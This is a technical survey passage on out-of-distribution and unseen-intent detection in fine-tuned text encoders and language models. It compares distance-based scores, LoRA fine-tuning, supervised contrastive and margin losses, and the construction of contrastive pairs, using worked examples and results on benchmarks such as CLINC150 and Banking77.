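Early stopping does not suit a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance, because its detection of unseen classes kept improving for most of the training. Nearest-neighbour distance detected them best after three or four epochs, when accuracy was 84% to 86%, compared with 89% at the end. That optimum is uncertain because the nearest-neighbour results changed by up to three points from one epoch to the next. A practitioner can look for a stopping point by holding a few known classes out of training and checking after each epoch how well the detector catches them.

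Freezing the encoder and training only the output layer would avoid the damage, but it makes the classifier much less accurate. On 20 Newsgroups, this approach reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 86% after ten. A simpler precaution is to take the embedding from before the extra layer that RoBERTa's classifier has between the encoder and the class scores. Using the embedding after that layer raised the Mahalanobis FPR95 from 28.5% to 37.3% on RTE and from 61.8% to 73.8% on SST-2. On the unseen news classes, the difference was only about one percentage point.

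### Larger models and low-rank adapters

The 2023 results are still the ones usually cited. Ganguly and colleagues named the trade-off the "fine-tuning paradox" in 2026 and cited Uppaal and colleagues for it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also relies on studies from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the nine-pair comparison on a current embedding model.

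The closest retest used generative language models. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, taking the last token's vector as the embedding. They fine-tuned the smallest with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

new weights = W + BA

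*A* and *B* are thin matrices whose shared dimension, here 16, limits how complex the correction can be. Liu and colleagues trained the model to write out the name of the class instead of adding a classifier. They used half of CLINC150's banking classes as known and half as unseen, and did the same with its travel classes. The Mahalanobis FPR95 on the unseen classes was:

| Model | Banking | Travel |
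|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 56.8% | 68.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| LLaMA-65B, untuned | 25.5% | 18.2% |

Fine-tuning helped with unseen classes, as it had with RoBERTa. On the banking requests, an untuned model nine times larger did about as well as the fine-tuned one. The loss in far-domain performance almost disappeared. With SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as in-distribution data, the fine-tuned 7B model misclassified less than 1% of texts from other tasks as in-distribution.

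When Liu and colleagues put a conventional classifier on the model and trained it on SST-2, distance-based detection deteriorated again. When they trained the model to write the label instead, class clusters also formed, but the OOD texts stayed separate from them. This suggests that much of the decline in RoBERTa's detection came from the classifier objective rather than the labels themselves, although the comparison covers only one ID dataset. Liu and colleagues also did not use IMDB as OOD data for SST-2, the hardest case for RoBERTa, because both are sentiment tasks, so they did not test whether the model still detects a known class in a new form.

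On the banking split, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached an AUROC of 82.1% and LLaMA-7B reached 95.8%. The error analysis shows that the larger model was better at distinguishing requests by meaning. With "bank balance" as a known class, RoBERTa accepted most requests from the unseen class "bill balance", such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected them, but it still accepted "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance.

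With Mahalanobis distance, these gains require a reasonable number of labelled examples. On the banking split, the detector's FPR95 was 61.4% with five examples per class, and with one example per class it flagged nothing as novel. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, gave an FPR95 of 25.5% with five examples per class. Talur and colleagues had a similar problem when they fitted Mahalanobis distance to 60 RoBERTa embeddings.

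LoRA itself probably accounts for little of the success. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared it with full fine-tuning on GPT models of several sizes, holding out classes from Banking77, a dataset of 77 kinds of banking request. For GPT-J, the largest model, AUROC was 93.7% with full fine-tuning and between 94.7% and 95.8% with LoRA. These results used scores from the classifier's outputs rather than distances, which worked poorly in the smaller models. On the smallest GPT-2 with LoRA, Mahalanobis distance reached only 75.3%, compared with 91.3% for the output-based score.

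*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) supports the same conclusion for ordinary classification. It compared 400-million-parameter models trained to recognise unsafe prompts, some with LoRA and some with full fine-tuning, with an 8-billion-parameter model that was only prompted. Every trained model beat the prompted one on familiar data but did worse on adversarial jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) and wrongly flagged many more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The differences between the trained and prompted models were larger than those between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

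A detector can also take its embedding from the adapters. *Beyond fine-tuning* (Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama2-7B with LoRA on medical exam questions and used the intermediate values *Ax* from all 32 layers as the embedding. When the OOD texts were clinical knowledge questions from another benchmark, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 81.4% with this embedding, compared with 42.8% with the last layer's ordinary output. Both embeddings exceeded 99% on law and computer science questions. The gain may partly come from using every layer, which helped untuned encoders too. It may also reflect a change of source, since a clinical question from another exam is hardly a new kind of request to a medical model.

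*LoRA-BAM* (2025) also monitors LoRA layers, but it adds a term to the training loss that keeps paraphrases of the same question close together, so that the monitor does not reject a familiar question in new words. Cross-entropy does this only indirectly, through the variety of wording within each class.

### The number and use of labels

If cross-entropy organises the embedding along at most *C* − 1 directions, a longer list of classes should leave more room to notice a new one. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, offer some evidence. They compared Mahalanobis distance on a label-trained model with a score that needs no labels:

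score = p_before(x) / p_after(x)

The score is the probability a language model gives to the text before further training on ID texts, divided by the probability it gives afterwards. A high score means that the training did little to make the text more likely.

On CLINC150, with 150 known classes, the label-based detector had an FPR95 of 9.2%, compared with 38% to 40% for the ratio. The ratio did better on SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant with five known classes, where its FPR95 was 3% to 9%, compared with 12.0% for the label-based detector. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. The number of classes can't be the only factor, because the label-based detector had an FPR95 of 0.8% on ROSTD, which has 13 known classes.

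A model can also learn directly from labels to recognise when a message fits none of the classes it is given. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA on five messages per class. Each message appears once with the three classes that an existing classifier ranks highest, and the model learns to pick the correct one. It appears again with three randomly chosen wrong classes, and the model learns to label it out of scope. For example, a report of a lost card becomes an OOD example when the options are "account balance", "exchange rate" and "change PIN". The method needs no real OOD messages, but random wrong options are often easy to reject, while an unknown request that closely resembles a listed class is harder to detect.

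## Adding a contrastive loss

Cross-entropy compares each text with one vector per class, whereas a contrastive loss compares the texts in a training batch with one another, pulling texts of the same class together and pushing texts of different classes apart. Tighter classes should leave more empty space between them, so that an unknown request falls far enough from every class for a distance to detect it. In 2021 *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* tested this idea with two losses, the existing supervised contrastive loss and a new margin-based one.

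### The supervised contrastive loss

Suppose a batch holds *M* labelled texts. For text *i*, let zᵢ be its embedding scaled to length one, and let P(i) be the other texts in the batch with the same label, |P(i)| in number. The loss is

loss = −(1/M) Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

Here *p* runs over P(i), and *a* runs over every text in the batch except *i*. The dot product zᵢ·zₚ is the cosine similarity of texts *i* and *p*, between −1 and 1, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The loss has the same form as the one used to train embedding models on pairs, except that any text with the same label as *i* counts as a partner.

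Take an invented batch of four bank messages with embeddings of only two numbers:

| | Message | Class | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I have lost my card" | lost card | (1, 0) |
| 2 | "Can't find my card, is my money safe?" | lost card | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | "How much money do I have?" | account balance | (0, 1) |
| 4 | "What is my balance?" | account balance | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Message 2 is closer to message 3 than to message 1, its only partner. Its similarity is 0.6 to message 1, 0.8 to message 3 and 0 to message 4. With τ = 0.3, the three exponentials are 7.39, 14.39 and 1.00, so the fraction is 7.39/22.78 = 0.324 and the loss, minus its logarithm, is 1.126. Message 1 has similarities of 0.6, 0 and −0.8, which give a fraction of 0.874 and a loss of only 0.135. By symmetry, message 3 has the same loss as message 2, and message 4 has the same loss as message 1, so the average over the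 batch is 0.63. Most of it comes from messages 2 and 3, which are both about money and are too close together.

The temperature controls how strongly the loss concentrates on such near misses. The push between message 2 and an outsider is proportional to the outsider's exponential. At τ = 0.3, message 3 therefore gets a push 14 times as strong as message 4's. The ratio would be about 2 at τ = 1 and nearly 3,000 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature focuses training almost entirely on the most confusable texts, including any mislabelled ones.

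The contrastive loss doesn't train the output layer, so Zhou, Liu and Chen add it to cross-entropy:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × contrastive loss

The loss weight λ balances the contrastive loss against cross-entropy. With RoBERTa, they used λ = 2 for both contrastive losses and τ = 0.3. For a text that the classifier rates 90% likely to belong to its correct class, cross-entropy is about 0.1, while the batch above would contribute 2 × 0.63 = 1.26. The contrastive term can therefore dominate training once the classifier is mostly right. They chose λ to give a small contrastive loss and good accuracy on held-out ID data. This requires no OOD examples, but it doesn't measure how well the detector will work.

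### The margin loss

The supervised contrastive loss has almost no effect on a text whose partners are already much more similar to it than the outsiders are. Zhou, Liu and Chen wanted a loss that would keep separating the classes past that point. Their margin loss uses squared distances between the unscaled embeddings hᵢ, each with *d* numbers. Let N(i) be the texts in the batch from other classes, indexed by *n*:

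pull = Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σₚ ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖²

push = Σᵢ (1/|N(i)|) Σₙ max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²)

margin loss = (pull + push) / (dM)

The pull term penalises any distance between texts of the same class. The push term penalises texts of different classes only if their squared distance is below the margin ξ. Tuning a fixed margin requires OOD examples, so ξ is recomputed for each batch as the largest squared distance between any two of its texts that share a class.

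We can reuse the vectors from the four-message batch as unscaled embeddings. Both same-class pairs have a squared distance of 0.8, so the margin ξ is 0.8 and the pull is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Messages 2 and 3 have a squared distance of 0.4, which is 0.4 short of the margin. Every other pair from different classes meets the margin. The push averages each message's shortfalls over the two messages from the other class, so messages 2 and 3 add 0.4/2 = 0.2 each, and the push is 0.4. With *d* = 2 and *M* = 4, the margin loss is (3.2 + 0.4)/(2 × 4) = 0.45.

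The push stops once every different-class pair is further apart than the widest same-class pair, but the pull continues, with a strength that depends only on how far a text is from its partners. The loss therefore keeps shrinking the classes long after they have separated, which is its main practical difference from the supervised contrastive loss. It also has a degenerate solution in which every embedding is at the same point, so that all the distances and the margin are zero, and so is the loss. Cross-entropy prevents this because the classifier still has to tell the classes apart.

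### Finding partners in a batch

Both losses pull texts of the same class together, so a text needs a partner, meaning another text of its class in the same batch. With two sentiment classes and a batch of 32, each text has about 15 partners. With 20 equally common classes and the same batch size, about a fifth of the texts have none. With the 150 classes of CLINC150, 81% have none, so the loss would mostly push texts of different classes apart.

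A single partner is also a noisy guide to where the class lies. The simplest remedy is to build each batch deliberately, for instance from eight classes with four texts each. The intent-detection papers use other methods:

- **Larger batches.** Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, raised the batch size from 50 to 200 on CLINC150. The F1 score for out-of-scope requests rose only from 67.7% to 68.6%.
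- **Altered copies.** Zeng and colleagues also added a copy of each text, shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Wang and Mine (2024), in *One Stone, Four Birds*, encode each text twice with different random parts of the network switched off, which guarantees every text one partner. They report that this had worked better than shifted copies in their earlier work. (Rewriting the text itself is a different technique, with its own section below.)
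- **A queue.** The encoder's recent outputs stay in memory as additional partners and outsiders. A queue of 7,500 embeddings holds about 50 for each CLINC150 class.

### Results on texts from other tasks

Zhou, Liu and Chen fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for ten epochs on each of four ID datasets: SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, a set of questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer expected. They took OOD texts from those of the four datasets that had a different task, and from two collections of inference pairs, a set of image captions and the English side of a translation dataset. They trained with cross-entropy alone and with each contrastive loss added, and averaged five runs of each.

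They then scored every model in four ways. Two scores use the classifier's outputs: its highest class probability, and an "energy" score that sums the exponentials of all the class scores. The other two use the embeddings: Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, and cosine similarity to the nearest ID text. They fitted the embedding scores to a held-back validation set instead of the training texts. These are the averages over the four ID datasets, as AUROC / FPR95:

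| Training | Highest probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.1% / 35.0% | 94.0% / 34.7% | 98.5% / 7.3% | 98.2% / 9.7% |
| + supervised contrastive | 90.4% / 46.3% | 90.5% / 43.5% | 98.3% / 10.5% | 97.7% / 13.0% |
| + margin | 93.0% / 33.7% | 93.9% / 31.0% | 99.5% / 1.7% | 99.0% / 3.8% |

The choice of score made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Switching from the highest probability to Mahalanobis distance cut FPR95 from 35.0% to 7.3% without any contrastive loss. Adding the margin loss cut it further to 1.7%, while adding the supervised contrastive loss instead raised it to 10.5%. With the margin loss, classification accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the cross-entropy model's on every dataset.

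The margin loss also helped smaller and older encoders. With Mahalanobis distance, it reduced FPR95 from 21.5% to 8.1% for BERT-base and from 9.3% to 2.0% for RoBERTa-base. A version of the margin loss that used cosine similarity, as the supervised contrastive loss does, still reached an FPR95 of 3.0%, so the margin loss's advantage doesn't come from using Euclidean distance.

The average hides a very uneven gain. These are the Mahalanobis FPR95 figures for each ID dataset:

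| ID data | Cross-entropy | + supervised contrastive | + margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.3% | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| IMDB | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| TREC-10 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.3% | 11.6% | 6.0% |

About four-fifths of the margin loss's improvement came from SST-2. The largest change there was on newsgroup posts, which the cross-entropy detector misclassified as film-review extracts 39.5% of the time and the margin-trained detector never did. These two kinds of text are easy to tell apart, and a detector could do it from length alone.

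The comparison also lacks an untuned encoder. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data, the margin-trained model accepted 11.1% of the RTE inference pairs, 9.6% of the MNLI pairs and 6.9% of the image captions. The untuned RoBERTa-base that Uppaal and colleagues tested in 2023 accepted 0.0% of each. The models differ in size, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that on these datasets the margin loss recovers part of the detection ability lost in fine-tuning and adds little to what the pretrained encoder could already do.

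### Holding out a class from the same collection

Zhou, Liu and Chen also ran a test much closer to the bank's problem. They removed one random class from a dataset, trained on the others and treated the removed class as OOD, so that the known and unknown texts came from the same source. They repeated this five times for each dataset and reported the averages, again as AUROC / FPR95:

| Training and score | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups |
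|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, highest probability | 73.7% / 56.5% | 76.4% / 80.7% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 75.5% / 56.1% | 77.2% / 74.1% |
| + margin, highest probability | 64.1% / 66.4% | 74.6% / 82.0% |
| + margin, Mahalanobis | 76.6% / 61.3% | 78.5% / 72.7% |

The margin loss raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by 1.1 points on TREC-10 and 1.3 on 20 Newsgroups, but it worsened FPR95 on TREC-10 from 56.1% to 61.3%. The paper doesn't report the spread across its five trials, and results must vary a good deal with which class is held out, so a difference of about one point could easily be due to chance. When set to accept 95% of examples from known classes, even the best detector accepted 61% of examples from the unseen class on TREC-10 and 73% on 20 Newsgroups.

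The same method on the same 20 Newsgroups data therefore has an FPR95 of 6.0% or 72.7%, depending on where the OOD texts come from. The headline figure of 1.7% comes entirely from pairs that differ in task and form as well as class. It is good evidence that the margin loss helps a fine-tuned detector detect far-domain inputs, but very little evidence about whether the loss helps with new meaning in familiar wording.

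A small calculation suggests why the two results differ. Suppose known texts typically lie a distance *r* from their class centre, and unknown texts lie a distance *R* from it. Mahalanobis distance measures in units of the known spread, so what matters is roughly R/r. If training multiplies *r* by *c* and *R* by *c′*, the ratio becomes

(c′/c) × (R/r)

Tightening the known classes improves detection only if the unknown texts tighten less. An image caption shares few of the features that the encoder has learned to compress, so *c′* can stay well above *c*. But a question of an unseen type looks like the other questions, so the encoder is likely to pull it toward the nearest known type too.

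### Unknown requests to chatbots

Chatbot research has tested contrastive losses on unseen classes much more often, but it usually reports a different metric, the F1 score for the rejected class. This score is calculated at one chosen threshold and combines the share of unknown requests caught with the share of rejections that were correct.

Zeng and colleagues trained BERT on CLINC150 with the supervised contrastive loss, fine-tuned it with cross-entropy, and then scored requests by Mahalanobis distance. F1 on out-of-scope requests rose from 66.2% to 68.0%. The gain was larger when labels were scarce. For an older type of network trained on 10% of the data, F1 rose from 42.2% to 50.1%.

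With the older network, cross-entropy alone gave 65.2%. Contrastive training before cross-entropy raised this to 67.7%, and using both losses at once gave 67.3%. Contrastive training after cross-entropy lowered it to 63.4% and also reduced accuracy by four points. Zeng and colleagues explain that late contrastive training rearranges the embeddings without keeping them matched to the output layer.

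Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification* (a different Zhou and Liu from the margin-loss paper), changed the contrastive loss so that it pulls a text toward only its *k* nearest neighbours in its class, rather than toward the whole class, and pushes it away from other classes. They draw the neighbours from a queue and score requests with the local outlier factor (LOF), which flags a text when the area around it is much sparser than the areas around its neighbours.

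They tested it by keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes and treating the rest as unknown. BANKING is the Banking77 dataset, and StackOverflow is a set of technical question titles in 20 classes. The table gives F1 for the unknown classes. The top row is an added calculation for a detector that rejects every message:

| Method | BANKING 25 / 50 / 75% known | StackOverflow 25 / 50 / 75% known |
|---|---|---|
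| Reject everything | 86 / 67 / 40 | 86 / 67 / 40 |
| Cross-entropy | 62.5 / 60.3 / 56.9 | 42.5 / 56.8 / 54.1 |
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis | 89.4 / 80.0 / 64.5 | 89.0 / 84.4 / 68.8 |
| Supervised contrastive, LOF | 89.0 / 80.4 / 65.1 | 84.5 / 85.0 / 71.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour contrastive, LOF | 90.2 / 83.6 / 67.7 | 92.7 / 88.4 / 74.2 |

When only a quarter of the classes are known, three quarters of the test messages are unknown, and a detector that rejects every message gets an F1 of 86%. An F1 of 90% is only four points above that baseline. The baseline falls as more classes become known, so the fall in F1 from left to right doesn't by itself mean that the task is getting harder.

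In the table, supervised contrastive training scores up to 50 points higher than cross-entropy on unseen classes, but Zhou and colleagues ran the contrastive rows themselves and copied the cross-entropy row from another paper. Differences in thresholds or code could account for much of the gap, especially since cross-entropy scored well below the reject-everything baseline in several columns.

Later figures make this more likely. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods in one toolkit, TEXTOIR. On BANKING, as the share of known classes rose, nearest-neighbour contrastive learning scored 79.3%, 67.2% and 51.4%, while LOF on BERT with no contrastive loss scored 72.6%, 66.8% and 54.2%. On CLINC150 the two methods were within two points of each other at every share. Under these common conditions, the contrastive loss clearly helped in only one of the six settings.

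On StackOverflow, the same table gives nearest-neighbour contrastive learning an F1 of 15.3% with a quarter of the classes known, compared with the 92.7% originally reported. The cause is probably the LOF score or its threshold rather than the contrastive loss, because the other LOF-based methods in the table also fail on that dataset, one of them with 4.2%. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), which used the method as its baseline, found that its accuracy on unknown StackOverflow requests was between 31% and 54%. Accuracy is a different measure from F1, but these figures are also well below the original result.

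### Successors that leave the encoder alone

More recent systems rely less on the encoder and more on the decision boundary. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) trains the encoder with distance information and also learns a boundary for each class. Its F1 on unseen BANKING classes was 86.6%, 81.9% and 69.4%, a point or two higher than with the same boundaries but no distance-aware training.

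Rashwan and colleagues freeze two sentence encoders and train only a small classifier. They mix the embeddings of two known classes to make artificial outliers, and add these to the training data along with unrelated questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. F1 on BANKING rose to 96.6%, 94.4% and 91.2%. However, their test set includes 1,200 out-of-scope requests from CLINC150, many of which have nothing to do with banking and are probably easier to reject than an unseen banking request.

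Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, go further and train no encoder for detection. They use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a general-purpose embedding model with 22 million parameters. They split each known class into two clusters and draw a boundary around each:

radius = μ + λσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's texts to its centre, and λ, which is unrelated to the loss weight above, sets how wide the boundary is. A text outside every boundary counts as unknown. F1 on unseen classes was 94.0%, 88.2% and 86.5% on BANKING, and 94.5%, 89.7% and 75.6% on StackOverflow, higher than for every older method in the comparison.

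This result weakens the case for contrastive fine-tuning, since a small embedding model beat encoders trained on the labels, but it is not conclusive. Xu, Kang and Lü used some out-of-scope samples to choose λ, while the older methods use none. Their system also often did worse on the known classes. On CLINC150 with 75% of the classes known, its F1 for known requests was 66.3%, compared with 88.4% for the learned boundaries. They attribute this to the separate models that sort accepted requests, but a boundary that wrongly rejects known requests would also lower F1. They did not test a single cluster per class, so the gain may come from the encoder rather than the clusters.

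### Does tightening a class discard what an unseen class needs?

Both losses train an encoder to give texts of the same class similar embeddings. In the extreme case, called class collapse, every text in a class gets the same embedding. The embedding then records only which class a text resembles most.

Suppose the bank's "replace card" class includes "my card is cracked" and "my husband's card is cracked". To bring these together, the encoder has to ignore whose card it is. But "please add my daughter to my card" differs from the known requests partly because it involves another person. An encoder that has learned to ignore who is involved may place this message inside a known class.

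Zhou and colleagues give a geometric version of the argument. Unknown requests can lie between known classes or inside the region that one class covers. Tightening a class moves its members closer to any unknown request inside its region, which makes that request look more familiar. They designed the nearest-neighbour loss to leave gaps within a class open. As they raised *k*, so that the loss pulled each text toward more of its class, detection improved and then declined. This fits the argument, although detection varied by only about a point.

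The most direct evidence comes from a related task. Mou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Watch the Neighbors*, trained BERT on 80% of the BANKING classes and then grouped requests from the other 20%. This works only if the encoder has kept features that distinguish classes it wasn't trained on. With k-means, a standard grouping method, accuracy was 51.7% after training with cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss, and 63.6% after training with cross-entropy and a nearest-neighbour version of that loss. On HWU64, a set of requests from 21 domains, the nearest-neighbour version raised accuracy from 57.0% to 72.5%.

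Pulling whole classes together therefore discarded useful information, but most of the difference disappeared when Mou and colleagues let the encoder continue learning from the unlabelled held-out requests. Accuracy was then 67.7% with cross-entropy alone, 69.6% with the supervised contrastive loss added and 71.1% with the nearest-neighbour version. The supervised contrastive loss beat plain cross-entropy here, so tighter classes are not always worse. The task also measures how well the encoder separates unseen classes from one another, which is related to, but different from, separating them from known classes.

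One reply is that real training rarely reaches collapse. Zeng and colleagues found that their contrastive stage reduced the average variance within a class by only about a fifth. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that an encoder can minimise the supervised contrastive loss without collapsing its classes, although the minimum with the smallest weights does collapse them. Early in training, the usual method learned the features that distinguish subgroups within a class, but it later unlearned them, which is an argument for stopping early. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives how much variance within a class should remain under given training settings, and which settings prevent collapse.

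Other papers argue that collapse helps detection. *NECO* (2023), which studies image classifiers, cites work that found better OOD detection in collapsed models, and *MahaVar* (2026) uses the regular arrangement of collapsed classes as a reference for spotting anomalies. But *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a finding that nearly collapsed embeddings make OOD inputs harder to separate, and reports that collapse is especially severe in models trained on a single domain.

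These findings can all be true because the effect depends on where the encoder places the unknown inputs. Tight classes make an unknown input easier to detect if it falls outside them, but harder if the encoder has drawn it inside. Newsgroup posts fell outside the film-review classes, and the detector trained with the margin loss caught them all. A bank's messages come from a single domain, and its unknown requests share most of their wording with the known ones, so the loss is more likely to hurt detection there than the 1.7% average suggests.

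## Choosing contrastive pairs that separate meaning from form

The contrastive losses described so far take their pairs from the class labels. If a bank's training messages are all polite, full sentences, none of these pairs shows the encoder that "card gone" means the same as "I have lost my card". A practitioner can supply that information by choosing or writing pairs.

Labels alone cannot establish which features carry meaning. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any learning method, there is a family of problems where one classifier is 90% accurate on every problem, but the method, given labelled data from one of them, does no better than chance on some other. The proof constructs two families that can produce identical training data but need different classifiers. Choosing between them therefore requires extra knowledge about which features carry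 meaning, and contrastive pairs are one way to provide it.

### What a pair teaches the encoder

A contrastive loss pulls a text toward its positives and pushes it away from its negatives. Training therefore keeps the features that distinguish a text from its negatives and discards those that vary among its positives.

Suppose an encoder records only a message's meaning, with weight *a*, and its form, with weight *b*. A difference in meaning adds *a*² to the squared distance between two messages, and a difference in form adds *b*². The margin loss then has these effects:

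| Pair | Squared distance | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: same meaning, different form | b² | Shrinks *b* |
| Negative: different meaning, same form | a² | Raises *a* |
| Negative: different meaning and form | a² + b² | Raises *a*, *b* or both |

If *b* is large enough, the encoder can satisfy the loss on the last kind of pair with *a* = 0, and so learn nothing about meaning. Film reviews paired with bank messages are negatives of this kind.

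When every training message is polite, *b* appears in none of the pairs, and the loss leaves it wherever pretraining put it. (A real encoder doesn't store meaning and form separately, so training may still change its sensitivity to form as a side effect.)

### Two recipes for one message

Take the message "Hello, I have lost my card. Please block it." One recipe writes positives that keep the request and change the style:

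- "lost my card, block it pls"
- "I am writing to report the loss of my card and to request that you block it."
- "um yeah so I can't find my card and I need it blocked"

The other recipe writes negatives that keep the style and change the request:

- "Hello, I have found my card. Please unblock it."
- "Hello, I have lost my PIN. Please resend it."

The positive pairs make the encoder less sensitive to form, and the negative pairs make it more sensitive to small changes in content. Without the negatives, the encoder can still discard content that it did not need for the known classes. Its sensitivity to slang changes little if it is trained only on the negatives.

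The bank still has to decide which changes matter. "Hello, my daughter has lost her card. Please block it." is a positive if the bank handles relatives' cards the same way, and a negative if it doesn't. The negatives also train the encoder only on the distinctions they contain. If they all swap one object for another, the encoder gets little training in distinguishing messages by who is asking.

In *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) used both recipes for a related task, deciding whether a document supports a claim. They made positives by translating each document and claim into French, Spanish or Chinese and back into English. Their negatives were claims about the same document with the opposite label. Average F1 over 11 tests was 79.1%, compared with 77.4% when they paired texts at random according to their labels and 76.8%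 without contrastive training.

About four-fifths of each gain came from a single test, on summaries of CNN articles. On the other ten tests, the three averages were within half a point of one another, so the gains are weak evidence that careful pairing helps in general. The choice of rewrites did matter, as average F1 was 72.0% with translation through Spanish alone, 75.6% with French alone and 77.4% with Chinese alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation through Spanish changes sentence structure too little to make useful positives.

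### BARLE: the recipe in reverse

The same technique can make an encoder more sensitive to background. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BARLE*, wanted to detect known classes in a new domain or style, so they wrote texts that kept the label but changed the subject matter, and used them as negatives. Their procedure was:

1. Hide a randomly chosen word, leaving very common words such as "the" alone.
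2. Have DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, predict the hidden word, and draw a replacement from its 100 likeliest candidates.
3. Repeat until a set share of the words has changed. They recommend about 10% for short texts and 50% for texts of several hundred words.
4. Add the result to the training data, with one rewrite for each original.

One rewrite changed "A sane and breathtakingly creative film" to "a massive and perfectly executed painting", which is still praise but no longer about a film. A margin loss, called the background loss, then treated all the originals as one class and all the rewrites as another.

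The positives for an original therefore included both favourable and unfavourable reviews. On its own, this loss would preserve subject matter and discard sentiment, so Duan and colleagues combined it with cross-entropy and a second margin loss based on the sentiment labels. These are the results with SST-2 as ID data and IMDB as OOD data, averaged over four novelty scores:

| Contrastive losses | AUROC | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
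|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87.7% | 45.9% | 96.0% |
| Class loss | 89.9% | 43.8% | 95.6% |
| Background loss | 92.7% | 42.4% | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.9% | 38.0% | 95.4% |

The background loss raised AUROC by 5.0 points, and the class loss raised it by 2.2. Most of the combined gain came from the two scores that use the classifier's outputs. For example, the AUROC of the highest class probability rose from 75.6% to 92.7%. Mahalanobis distance had already reached 99.3% without either loss and rose only to 99.9%.

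Distance-based detection improved much more on harder dataset pairs. With Amazon product reviews as in-distribution data and IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution data, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 53.7% to 80.3%, and FPR95 fell from 96.4% to 65.0%. This is good evidence that the choice of contrastive pairs can change what an encoder responds to, but the change here is the wrong one for a bank that wants to accept familiar requests written in slang.

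Duan and colleagues did not test semantic shift, so their results do not show whether the background loss helps or harms detecting new classes. They also did not test the reverse arrangement, with the rewrites as positives.

The rewriting method suits sentiment better than requests. A review can remain favourable when its subject changes, but replacing "lost" or "block" in a bank message usually changes what the customer wants. When the same method was applied to a topic classifier, Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 88.8% to 96.0%. However, a new subject may mean a new label in that task, so some of the supposed background changes may have been changes of class.

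### Altering content to imitate new classes

In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) altered the words that indicate the class. They fine-tuned a classifier and ranked the tokens in each training text by how strongly the model's first-token vector attended to them. They then masked the tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the text's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class after each step. They stopped when the text was further from its nearest class than any genuine training text was.

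The altered texts served as an additional class in the margin loss. During this second round of training, random words replaced the masks. The following Mahalanobis results, as AUROC / FPR95, are for RoBERTa-base:

| Test | Cross-entropy | + margin loss | + altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 known classes and 36 unseen | 79.8% / 68.7% | 80.2% / 66.2% | 81.8% / 65.5% |
| CLINC150 out-of-scope requests, 50 examples per class | 96.8% / 17.6% | 97.4% / 13.9% | 97.5% / 12.1% |
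| SST-2 and Yelp reviews | 64.6% / 93.5% | 90.2% / 60.2% | 92.8% / 36.8% |

The altered texts reduced FPR95 on unseen news classes by less than a point beyond the margin loss, but by 23 points on background shift. If the altered texts are meant to imitate new classes, the larger reduction should be on unseen classes. A likely reason for the result is that random words make a sentence badly formed as well as changing its meaning, so the encoder can learn to detect broken text.

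Kim and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 61% on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. They count these reviews as semantic shift, but a favourable review rewritten as an unfavourable one still belongs to a known class, so a detector of new classes should accept it.

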